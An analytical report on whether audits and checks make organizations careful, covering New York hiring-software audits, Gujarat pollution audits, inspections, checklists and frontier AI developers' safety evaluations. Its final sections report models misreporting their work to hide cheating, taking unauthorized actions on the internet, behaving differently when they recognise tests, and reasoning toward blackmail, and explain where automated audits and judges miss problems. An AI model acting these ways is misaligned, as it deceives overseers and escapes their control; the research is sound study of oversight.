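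DCI Consulting, which sells audits under the law, wrote that DCWP had promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and it told employers to prepare for stronger enforcement. There has been little public sign of stronger enforcement. DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which runs to June 2027, lists planned rules on subjects including hidden fees and horse-drawn cabs but none on hiring software, although DCWP could pursue employers without new rules. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes a drive against hidden fees and deceptive subscriptions. In August 2026 the employment lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026) still presented the Comptroller's audit as the main development under the city's law. No fine or amendment appears to have become public.

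### Whether employers looked further

The best evidence that organizations searched harder for harm comes from cases where the first results were bad. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that some clients held back data at first but gave full access once the initial results indicated a problem. Another compared clients' reactions to the stages of grief, saying they first insisted that they must have sent the wrong data, then despaired, and eventually accepted the result. A client that shares more data after a bad result may be trying to find the cause of the disparity, or may just be hoping for a better number. Groves and colleagues report no account of a client that opened up its data after a good result.

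A few employers may have withdrawn their tools. One told Wright and colleagues that it used hiring software elsewhere but chose not to use it for New York jobs, to comply with the law. That protects New Yorkers if the software is biased, but the employer never has to find out whether it is, and applicants in other cities still face it. The employer that took down its unfavourable audit may also have stopped using its tool.

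Some auditors thought the law had changed how clients work. One said it got clients thinking about responsible AI and gave them a single document describing their system. Another said such a document helped ordinary staff see that they could have a say in how their company used AI. Either effect could plausibly lead a company to look for harm beyond what the audit covers. But several interviewees also sold advice on responsible AI, and two said it paid better than the audits, so they had reason to be optimistic about the law's effects.

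Repeat audits often did not show whether employers had fixed anything. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 follow-up for 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Almost all of these employers kept the same auditor and the same type of data, and some follow-ups appeared to use data from the same period as the earlier reports. Where the ratios changed, the reports often did not identify the version of the tool, so a reader could not tell whether the employer had repaired it or merely had different applicants. The employers behind the other 12 reports may have dropped their tools, ignored the yearly deadline or posted a new audit somewhere the researchers didn't look.

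The evidence of false assurance is better, at least in how companies describe audit results. One software maker wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool on anything. They did not ask whether employers believed these descriptions or cut back other checks because of them.

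The law's weakness is enough to explain why so few employers visibly looked further for harm. They could skip the audit by deciding that the law did not cover them, or withhold the result, with little risk of a fine. Those that published had no duty to investigate even a very low ratio. Employers therefore had the same legal obligations after a good result as after a bad one, and a lack of effort after a good result cannot be attributed to the pass. Researchers could test whether passing matters by comparing what employers with lowest ratios just above and just below 0.8 did in the following year, since their tools should be about equally fair. But if employers tend to hide results just below 0.8, a comparison based on published audits would be misleading.

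In the law's defense, it was a first attempt. One auditor compared it to the first pancake, which always turns out badly but has to be made before the better ones. Wright and colleagues criticize the law but think it can do good by making employers measure what their tools do, discuss the results and consider whether they need the tools at all.

The law has also created the first substantial public record of how hiring software treats different groups. Before 2023, outsiders depended largely on companies such as HireVue and pymetrics to volunteer this information. The new record is easily lost, because DCWP keeps no central collection and employers often replace an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so Gerchick and colleagues had to save permanent copies themselves. But they could calculate the effect of missing data only because the law makes employers disclose how many applicants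 the audit left out for lack of demographic information. Employers may not have looked any harder for harm after their audits, but outsiders can now look for it, at least among the employers that chose to publish.

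## What inspections, certificates and checklists did in other fields

Nobody measured what happened to job applicants after New York's bias audits, but researchers in some older fields have measured pollution, injuries, data breaches or deaths after a check. Most compared organizations that faced a check with organizations that did not, or well-supervised auditors with poorly supervised ones. They rarely separated organizations that passed from those that failed, so their results show more about whether checking makes people careful than about the effect of passing.

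### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its dirtier factories to commission a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visit the plant three times a year, measure pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and report to the state's pollution regulator, which can fine the plant or close it. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the regulator, that changed this arrangement for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants.

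In the chosen plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central fund. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The other plants kept the old system and reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average. Textile plants were the most common type, and a proper audit of one cost an estimated 40,000 rupees, so some auditors had probably not been taking all the measurements.

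Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors did not know this would happen.

| | Auditors' readings within the legal limit | Rechecked readings within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | about 85% | about 56% |
| Reformed system | about 67% | about 62% |

Under the old system, the regulator could learn very little from a pass. When the colleges rechecked readings, about 44% of them were over the limit, compared with at least 34% of those that auditors had reported as within it.

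Under the old system, 73% of the auditors' readings for soot and dust lay between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the rechecks. Factories knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their filters harder that day, much as an AI model might behave better when it recognises a test. But that would not easily explain the clustering, because emissions vary too much for most plants to land in that range on purpose. Audit firms that worked in both groups of plants reported higher pollution in the reformed group, so the reform did not simply attract more honest auditors.

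About six months after the last audit visit, surveyors measured pollution at both groups of plants and found it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for some of that gap, and capping the highest 1% of readings cuts it to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The dirtiest plants had cut their pollution, but most of those slightly over the limit had not.

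Duflo and colleagues trace this to the regulator's penalties. Plants less than 50% over the limit received a closure warning or had their power cut in under 10% of cases, compared with over 70% for plants at more than ten times the limit. The factories responded much more to the likely penalty than to the legal limit.

The old passing reports in Gujarat do not seem to have misled anyone in authority. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Bad audits can therefore do damage without creating false assurance, as they did here by leaving the regulator without the evidence it needed to act against the worst polluters.

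The experiment is unusually strong because it combined random assignment with independent measurements of both the reports and the pollution. But the researchers tested the reforms as a package, so they could not establish how much each part contributed. The rechecks measured the same pollutants at the same outlets as the original audits, so they could reveal made-up readings but not a pollutant missing from the list. Rerunning a fairness toolkit to check a company's result has the same limit, and many of the harms that matter have no independent measurement comparable to a chimney reading.

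### What supply-chain auditors write down

Brands that buy from overseas factories often send auditors to look for child labour, underpayment, blocked fire exits and other breaches of their codes of conduct. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed 16,795 such audits that one large auditing company conducted at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. They compared audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories could not explain the results.

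The average audit recorded 6.5 violations. Auditors recorded 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the brand did, and 4% fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before. All-female teams recorded about 6% more than all-male teams, and mixed teams about 7% more. Teams also typically recorded one more violation when their best-trained member had taken seven more courses.

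Short and colleagues suggest that returning auditors may become friendly with the managers or concentrate on the problems they noticed last time. Automated audits avoid the first problem, but running the same toolkit every year makes the second worse, because a human auditor might notice something new.

Auditors recorded 2.8 fewer violations at a factory's fourth audit than at its first. The factories may have fixed their problems or learned to hide them. Unannounced audits found only 0.2 more violations than announced ones, which is slight evidence against hiding, and the difference was not statistically significant. But nobody rechecked the auditors' work, as the colleges had in Gujarat, so the records can't show whether factories improved or hid violations. The brands also decided who would pay for the audits. Nothing they told the researchers' contacts suggested that they made worse factories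 pay, but they did not choose at random.

### Safety inspections in California

Government safety inspectors have more power than either group of auditors. They can walk through a workplace, examine anything they notice and order the employer to fix it. From 1996 to 2006, California's safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency had not chosen.

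After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to just under 18%. The cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost sales, jobs or creditworthiness. Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that the improvement appeared to last at least five years, as long as the team had followed the firms.

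Levine and colleagues used workers' compensation claims instead of employers' own injury logs because an inspection does not change the incentives for recording claims. Inspectors often find that the logs are incomplete and tell employers to keep better ones, so a workplace can become safer while its log shows more injuries. Anyone studying AI audits would have the same problem. A company that starts looking harder for harm will probably record more of it, and few AI harms leave an independent record comparable to an insurance claim.

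The agency chose workplaces at random, but the study was not quite a randomized trial. According to a U.S. Department of Labor review, the researchers did not have the list from which the agency had drawn its sample, so they chose comparison firms themselves, matching them by industry, region and size. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the chosen workplaces they visited. The department rated the causal evidence as "moderate", though it noted that the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

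Other studies have also mostly found that inspections help. Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health*, pooled research from high-income countries and found a 25% lower risk of injury at inspected workplaces (relative risk 0.75, 95% confidence interval 0.57 to 0.97). The risk of breaking safety rules was 32% lower, but the confidence interval (0.45 to 1.01) just included no effect.

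The pooled figure may overstate how much inspections reduce injuries. Inspectors often visit after a serious accident, and Levine notes that injury rates usually drop after a spike whether or not anyone inspects. The California study largely avoided this problem and found a smaller effect, although differences between countries and industries could also explain the gap.

These results are some of the best evidence that an outside check can make an organization more careful for years. They don't show what happened at workplaces where inspectors found nothing wrong, because the California estimate averages those inspections with ones that found violations. If a clean result made some employers careless, gains at other workplaces outweighed that effect. A toolkit that passes most systems would produce fewer such gains to offset any carelessness. Levine also lists information and greater awareness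 among the possible reasons for the improvement. An inspector can provide these by explaining a hazard to the people who work near it, but a pass from a toolkit doesn't.

### Certificates and the practice behind them

Certified organizations often have better records than others, but this may be because good organizations find it easier to get certified. Levine's testimony describes a US government programme that recognises employers for their safety practices. Its members have far fewer injuries than their industry average, but they needed low injury rates to join.

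Suppose 100 firms with average injury rates adopt the programme's methods, and the methods have no effect. Two years later, some firms will have had fewer injuries by luck, and only those firms will be allowed to join. The members will look safer than their competitors and will appear to have improved since adopting the methods. Comparing AI systems that passed an audit with systems that failed could mislead in much the same way.

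ISO 14001 is an international standard for how an organization manages its effect on the environment. It requires procedures such as setting targets and reviewing progress, but sets no limit on pollution. Aravind and Christmann (2011) compared the environmental performance of certified and uncertified facilities and found no significant difference overall. Certified facilities performed better than uncertified ones if they had implemented the standard well, but not if they had implemented it poorly.

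We would expect this result if some facilities held the certificate without following the standard in their daily work. A customer could not identify those facilities from the certificate alone. However, the comparison was observational, so it does not prove that better implementation caused the better performance. A plant with capable managers might both follow the standard closely and pollute less for other reasons.

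#### Security technology in hospitals

Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, looked for a similar divide among more than 5,000 US hospitals. They counted each hospital's security technologies, such as encryption and intrusion detection, and matched the counts with 938 data breaches between 2005 and 2013. The number of technologies did not by itself explain why some hospitals had fewer breaches.

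Angst and colleagues then used a statistical model to sort the hospitals into two groups according to how their chance of a breach changed over time. Investment in security was associated with fewer breaches among the group they called substantive adopters, though the benefit took time to appear, but not among the group they called symbolic adopters. They compare symbolic adoption to putting a burglar-alarm sticker on a house that has no alarm. Smaller, older and for-profit hospitals were more likely to be symbolic adopters, and teaching hospitals were less likely.

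The explanation is plausible, but the study supports it less strongly than the size of the dataset suggests. Nobody visited the hospitals to see whether staff were using the technology properly. The model sorted hospitals partly by their breach records, so the "symbolic" group's poor record isn't independent evidence that those hospitals bought security for show. They may instead have had less money for specialist staff, or attracted different attackers.

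The count of breaches is also debatable. When a hospital group suffered a breach, Angst and colleagues counted every hospital in it as affected, reasoning that most of them shared patient records. They identified 515 affected hospitals between 2005 and 2010, while an earlier study using the same databases had identified 234. The hospitals had also bought tools, not passed an inspection, so the study is relevant to whether owning an audit toolkit makes a company safer but provides little evidence about the effect of the toolkit's results.

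#### The Ali Enterprises fire

On September 11, 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi killed more than 250 workers. The Italian company RINA had certified the factory on August 20, according to a statement from the bodies behind the certificate in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Q & A*. The certificate, SA8000, covers nine areas, including health and safety. The building had barred windows and only one open exit, and some workers jumped from the upper floors to escape, according to a news report excerpted in the Centre's *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster*.

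A Pakistani court later convicted two men of starting the fire deliberately, but the arson does not explain why so many people could not get out.

The disaster is poor evidence that a pass makes people careless, because the owners had held the certificate for only three weeks and the bars had presumably been on the windows when the two inspectors visited. It is better evidence that inspectors can miss a hazard or let it through even when the inspection is supposed to cover it. A brand that relied on the certificate would have been falsely reassured about the factory, whatever the factory's owners believed.

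After the fire, the owners' lawyer cited the certificate to show that they had run the factory properly, according to a news report archived by News Sniffer. A pass can therefore help an organization defend itself over harm that the inspection should have caught, which is one reason a company might value a weak audit.

Soon after the fire, the bodies behind the certificate began their own investigation and suspended their work in Pakistan. When a coalition of labour and human rights groups later filed a complaint in Italy, RINA defended its work, Just Style (2018) reported. RINA then refused to sign a mediated agreement that would have paid the victims' families and required it to improve its audits, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit*. The fire is a single case, chosen because it went terribly wrong, so it cannot show how often certificates fail.

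### Surgical checklists

Surgical checklists are known for both a success and a disappointment. The World Health Organization's version has 19 items, which the surgical team goes through aloud at three points: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, the team confirms the patient's identity and the site of the operation, and checks that nobody has left a sponge inside the patient. The list is meant to make people do certain things and talk to one another, and unlike an audit toolkit, it does not produce a score.

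Haynes and colleagues (2009) tested a surgical checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries. Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied what happened when hospitals across Ontario, Canada, adopted such checklists as the province moved to require public reports on their use.

| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Before and after the checklist at 8 hospitals | Three months before and three months after adoption at 101 hospitals |
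| Operations | 3,733 before, 3,955 after | 109,341 before, 106,370 after |
| Deaths | Fell from 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% before, 0.65% after (not significant) |
| Complications | Fell from 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% before, 3.82% after (not significant) |
| Source of the figures | Data collectors who followed the patients | Routine health records |

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the Ontario result and the near-halving of deaths that Haynes and colleagues reported. In Ontario, the odds of death after hospitals adopted surgical checklists were 0.91 times the odds before, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03. The odds could have fallen by as much as a fifth, a worthwhile reduction that the study was unable to confirm, but they are very unlikely to have fallen by nearly half.

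The earlier study may have overestimated the benefit. It had no comparison hospitals, so any other improvement during the same months would have looked like an effect of the checklist. The staff knew researchers were watching them, which may have made them more careful. The eight hospitals had also agreed to take part and had local teams to train the staff, so they were probably keener than average.

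Ontario's hospitals may also have had less to gain. Their death rate was already below what the eight hospitals reached with the checklist, and in the earlier study deaths fell more at the hospitals in poorer countries. Routine health records also miss some complications, which could have hidden a modest improvement. Three months may have been too short for teams to get used to the new procedure.

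Lucian Leape, a surgeon and expert on patient safety, offered another explanation in an editorial published with the study. He argued that the checklist had probably failed because many teams had not really used it. Ontario's hospitals reported using their checklists in nearly every operation, but the researchers did not watch any operations to see how they were used. Leape thought that reporting rules like Ontario's encouraged hospitals to claim compliance without achieving it.

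Levy and colleagues (2012) observed 142 operations on children at another hospital. According to the hospital's records, teams had completed the part of the checklist due before the first cut every time, but no team had carried out all 13 items, and the average was four. This makes Leape's explanation credible, but it is not evidence about Ontario.

A better-designed trial suggests that checklists can work in wealthy countries. Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced the WHO checklist in random order to five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals, which let them separate the checklist's effect from general improvement over time. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which was not statistically significant. Ontario's disappointing results therefore probably had more to do with how hospitals introduced and used the checklist than with the checklist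 itself, though two hospitals are limited evidence for this.

Deaths and complications did not rise in Ontario, which is some reassurance that ticking the boxes did not make surgical teams much less careful about everything else. The confidence interval allows for only about a 3% increase in the odds of death. A real benefit from the checklist might have offset some extra carelessness, and a team's attention might slip only after years of routine. Even so, the figures look more like decoupling than crowding out.

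Surgeons have strong reasons to stay alert whatever is recorded on the checklist. They usually learn within days if a patient develops an infection or dies, and they may have to explain it to the family. The developers of a hiring system may never hear from the people it wrongly rejected. If they became less attentive after a good audit result, much less would prompt them to pay attention again.

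### When checks lead to better care

Who pays the auditor matters, but changing only that would probably not achieve much. In the supply-chain audits, a change of payer was associated with an 8% difference in recorded violations. The Gujarat reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but they also changed who chose the auditor, how much the auditor was paid and whether anyone checked the results. Duflo and colleagues argue that these changes depended on one another. If only the fees had risen, auditors could have kept the money and gone on inventing numbers. Randomly assigned auditors could not have done the work if the fee had not covered the cost of measuring.

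A company that runs an audit toolkit on its own system has more control over the result than a factory that hires its own auditor. It can choose the data, the groups and the threshold, and rerun the software with different choices if it dislikes the result. An outside auditor would not remove this control if the company still supplied the data, as many New York employers did.

Rechecks seem to influence auditors even when they aren't sure one will happen. In Gujarat, auditors' reported readings rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when their pay began to depend on rechecks. There was no randomly chosen group without the bonus, so something else could have caused the rise. Auditors whose readings had recently been rechecked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, where nobody had announced any rechecks. Duflo and colleagues consider this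 evidence tentative, but it suggests that a regulator might not need to repeat many audits.

Rechecking an automated audit should take little work, because the regulator can run the software again. But the regulator would need to draw its own sample of records, because rerunning the audit on the company's sample would only confirm the company's arithmetic. The spot checks that Galdon Clavell and González Sendino proposed for New York could then expose cherry-picked or invented data.

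Organizations also pay attention to what will happen if they fail. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found that certified firms in China adjusted how closely they followed ISO standards based on factors including their customers' preferences, how closely those customers monitored them and the penalties the firms expected. Schubert and colleagues cite earlier reviews that attribute much of the benefit of labour inspections to the threat of penalties.

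But penalties also make a false pass more valuable. Before the experiment, the Gujarat regulator could close a factory or cut off its power, and factories responded by buying clean reports. Once clean reports became harder to buy, the same penalties led the dirtiest factories to cut pollution. If New York imposed heavy fines for low impact ratios without checking the audits, employers might put more effort into choosing favourable data than into finding out why their software rejects people.

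Finally, people have to use the procedure as its designers intended, which is harder for an outsider to verify than a signature or a score. A facility can hold an ISO certificate without changing how it operates, and a surgical team can tick off a step it never carried out. Software is more dependable in that it calculates every metric requested, but people can still take shortcuts when they interpret the results. The Delft participants who declared a model satisfactory because a few arbitrary metrics looked good had run the toolkit correctly, so a regulator who checked only whether they had used it would have found nothing wrong.

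## How frontier developers use automated safety evaluations

The companies that build frontier models write their own rules about what a test result means, run most of the tests themselves and decide what to release. They also employ people full-time to find dangerous behaviour, so a good result may affect these companies differently than it affected the novices in the Delft study.

### Where a result decides who looks further

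OpenAI set out two stages of testing in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from new models. Automated "scalable evaluations" came first. OpenAI chose in advance a level of performance on these that would suggest a model might have reached the threshold for a dangerous capability. More resource-intensive "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) by experts, could then supply stronger evidence. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and could conclude that the model had reached the threshold, conclude that it had not, or ask for a deep dive. OpenAI's leadership made the final decision.

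Under a rule like this, a low score on the cheap tests can end the inquiry, although the advisory group can choose to continue it. As with the $50,000 review, whether this is a sensible way to save money depends on how often the cheap tests miss a dangerous model.

Anthropic used to have a comparable gate. In 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to release a model if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away from the existing Capability Thresholds", or if the model had crossed a threshold but the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy in February 2026 and has revised the new one four times. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8 and was still the newest version Anthropic listed in early December.

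Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes four thresholds. A model crosses one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and another if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. The third covers models with enough access and autonomy to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely, and the fourth covers models that can automate the work of large research teams. The policy attaches no test scores to these thresholds. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail on what evaluations will determine" whether a model has crossed one. It instead asks for a strong argument that the risk is low, with test results as part of the evidence.

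The decision path runs as follows:

1. When Anthropic releases a model, it judges whether the model is "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public. If so, it publishes an analysis of the new model. If not, the model waits for the next Risk Report, which comes out every three to six months whatever the test results.
2. For a Risk Report, Anthropic's experts assess each kind of risk and write a draft. Other staff look for weaknesses in it, and outsiders usually comment too.
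3. The chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about releasing or developing models.
4. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to govern the company, receive the decision afterwards. They have to approve the report themselves only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on a comparison with the risks from other companies' models.
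5. An outside reviewer has to examine the report if it covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. The trust can also request an outside review at any time.

People can therefore override a score in either direction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its September report on the abilities and test results of Claude Opus 5.5, gives an example of each. When tested as an agent without the safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic still released it, with safeguards. Anthropic also decided that the model had not reached the threshold for new biological weapons. It based that decision not on a single score but on several weaknesses that it had considered disqualifying in an earlier model.

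The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic relies too much on impressions when it judges whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the model had not crossed the threshold for new biological weapons, but wanted to know what higher number would have persuaded Anthropic that it had. In one exercise, teams of experts used Mythos 5.2 on difficult biology problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, although no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Nobody outside the company can say whether 30 days or a score of 5 would have crossed the threshold, a weakness the HireVue audit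 shared.

Mowshowitz disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold for automated research, which a model can cross by doubling the rate of AI progress. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had just estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9 and possibly as much as 3. The figures may not be comparable, because the policy counts progress in the models' overall capabilities, and researchers who work twice as fast do not necessarily produce twice the progress. The disagreement matters because if Anthropic decides that a model is below the threshold, its policy no longer obliges it to bring in an outside reviewer for a heavily redacted report. The company can still invite one, and in October it gave a METR team access similar to an employee's.

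Evaluators are also running out of tests hard enough to measure the most capable models. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. Outside evaluators in this position depend on the company for much of their evidence, as New York's auditors depended on employers and software makers.

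Anthropic responded to the shortage of informative tests in early 2026 by investigating more. In February it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the automated-research threshold then in force, so its policy did not require a detailed case about the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. But Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out the threshold now required assessments "more subjective than we would like", and it still published a report on the risk of sabotage, as it had promised to do for every later model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This is a documented case of a developer looking further after a formally favourable result, though the company had little confidence in that result.

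A yearly outside review of whether Anthropic follows its policy will do less to uncover danger because, according to the policy, it will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Michael Power observed something similar in auditors who examine an organization's controls instead of its work.

### An automated behavioural audit, step by step

Many of the tests behind these decisions measure what a model is able to do. A behavioural audit measures how it tends to act, for instance whether it lies to a user when lying would help it finish a task. Anthropic runs such audits on its own models and in October 2025 released a free tool for them, called Petri. An audit of this kind has five steps:

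1. A researcher describes a scenario in a few sentences. For example, the model under test might be a bookkeeping assistant that discovers its employer is hiding losses.
2. An auditor model turns this into a situation. It writes the assistant's instructions, plays the part of the employer, and makes up the files and emails that the assistant finds when it uses its software tools.
3. The target model, which is the one under test, responds over many turns. The auditor can change its approach along the way, or go back and try a different message.
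4. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it on a list of qualities, such as deception or cooperation with misuse.
5. Researchers compare the scores with those of earlier models and read some of the transcripts, typically the ones that the judge found most worrying.

An audit like this is more flexible than a fairness toolkit because the auditor model can follow up on an odd reply, but its coverage still depends on the scenarios. If people read only the transcripts with bad scores in the last step, they can correct the judge's false alarms but won't see the problems it missed.

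Reviewers can also dismiss a correct warning from an automated grader. In November, an independent tester ran Fable 5.2 through tasks that models can cheat on, and it almost never appeared to cheat. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the few transcripts the grader had marked as cheating seemed at first to be grading mistakes, because the model's account of its work was so convincing. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its code. The tester had nearly concluded from an excellent score and a quick skim that Anthropic had largely solved this kind of cheating.

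The auditor and judge are often closely related to the model they test. According to a summary of Anthropic's findings, *Automated Behavioral Audit*, the company used both the older Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview itself in these roles when it tested Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. The trends in the scores were consistent whichever model was used, so Mythos Preview did not seem to favour itself. Two models from the same company could still share a blind spot, which this comparison would not reveal.

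As at HireVue, a company can reduce a long assessment to one encouraging sentence for the public. Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as "our most aligned model to date on our automated behavioral audit", where "aligned" means roughly that the model behaves as its developer intends. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June, it reported that its automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour. The following month, Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during a security test.

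Anthropic combines audit results with other evidence when it assesses the risk from its models. One of the eight main claims in the misalignment chapter of its August *Risk Report* (2026) is that the models are "very unlikely" to have a severe, pervasive fault that Anthropic has not discovered. Four narrower claims support it. One relies on the alignment assessment and concludes only that such a fault is "unlikely". The others rely on experience with earlier models, experience with training processes that researchers deliberately designed to go wrong, and the way Anthropic trained the models in question.

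The combined case is stronger than any one part if the parts are independent, but they may not be entirely independent. Anthropic's good experience with earlier models presumably comes in part from similar audits, so a flaw in the method could weaken two parts of the case at once. The report also includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment, which is useful if it catches errors but is not an outside opinion.

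### Evaluation awareness

A frontier model may notice that a situation looks artificial and change what it does. A formula that scores job applicants, by contrast, produces the same output for the same application whether or not anyone is auditing it, though employers can still manipulate the audit by choosing favourable data.

Models' ability to recognise tests became a prominent problem in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests and had told researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." People reading a transcript can see when a model says it suspects a test. Newer methods use interpretability tools to look for unstated suspicion in the model's internal activity.

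Those tools reveal many more signs of test awareness than reading the transcripts does. *Evaluation Awareness*, another summary of Anthropic's work on Mythos Preview, breaks the behavioural audit down by turn. In 1.1% of turns, the model said that it might be in a test. In another 6.5%, only its internal activity pointed to such awareness, and 9.4% were unclear. Excluding the unclear turns, someone who read only the model's words would have noticed about one in seven of the turns with signs of awareness.

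The figures for Mythos 5.2 come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post that discusses the model's system card. An investigator with interpretability tools examined each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means no sign of evaluation awareness. Scores from 2 to 5 mean the evidence is weak, or the awareness is present but unconnected to anything the model does. Scores of 6 or higher mean the evidence connects the awareness to "a concrete choice or action the model takes". Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

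The 43% figure is the share of tests in which the model's recognition that it was being tested appeared to influence a choice. The share it recognised could be higher, since it may have recognised some tests without acting on it. The post's main criticism is that the system card gives almost no information about which way the choices went or how much they changed. The model might have refused a harmful request because it suspected a test, or it might only have mentioned the suspicion and then done what it would have done anyway.

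Some simple algebra shows why the missing information matters. Let $a$ be the share of transcripts in which awareness influences the model, $w$ the rate of bad behaviour in those transcripts, and $u$ the rate in all the others. The audit then measures

$$m = a\,w + (1-a)\,u$$

If the model treats real users as it treats tests that don't influence it in this way, $u$ is the rate that matters to the public. Suppose the audit finds bad behaviour in 1% of transcripts and $a$ is 0.43:

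| What awareness does to bad behaviour | Rate with real users |
|---|---|
| Leaves it as frequent as before | 1.0% |
| Cuts it to a fifth | 1.5% |
| Prevents it completely | 1.8% |
| Doubles it | 0.7% |

These corrections are modest, which is somewhat reassuring for common faults. But the calculation assumes that the tests the model recognises are otherwise like the rest, and the most extreme scenarios are probably the easiest to recognise. If a model recognised 95% of the tests for a rare, serious behaviour and always behaved well in them, a measured rate of 1% would correspond to 20% in real use. Anthropic ran into this difficulty in 2025 when it tested Claude Haiku 4.5 in contrived scenarios that gave the model the chance to blackmail someone or attempt murder. It declined to publish the full results because Haiku's output so often described the scenario as a test.

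#### Which way the effect runs

Several experiments suggest that awareness of being tested makes models behave better. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker describes a model that acted covertly more often after its reasoning about being in a test was removed, and less often after such reasoning was inserted from another transcript. Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview. According to *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, misaligned behaviour then rose, though not enormously, particularly cooperation with people trying to misuse the model. The critic of the Mythos 5.2 card wanted this kind of measurement.

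The effect of telling a model that it is being tested can differ sharply between models. In one experiment, peralice added a line telling the model that its task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment, which peralice calls tentative, took a few days and used a single task, chosen because earlier results suggested it would be revealing.

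Other results point the opposite way. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the evaluation's purpose moved its performance substantially in opposite directions. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* reports that Google DeepMind researchers found much the same with Gemini, which behaved less ethically when it took an artificial scenario for a puzzle or a hacking contest. In one case, it reasoned that blackmail was the intended solution.

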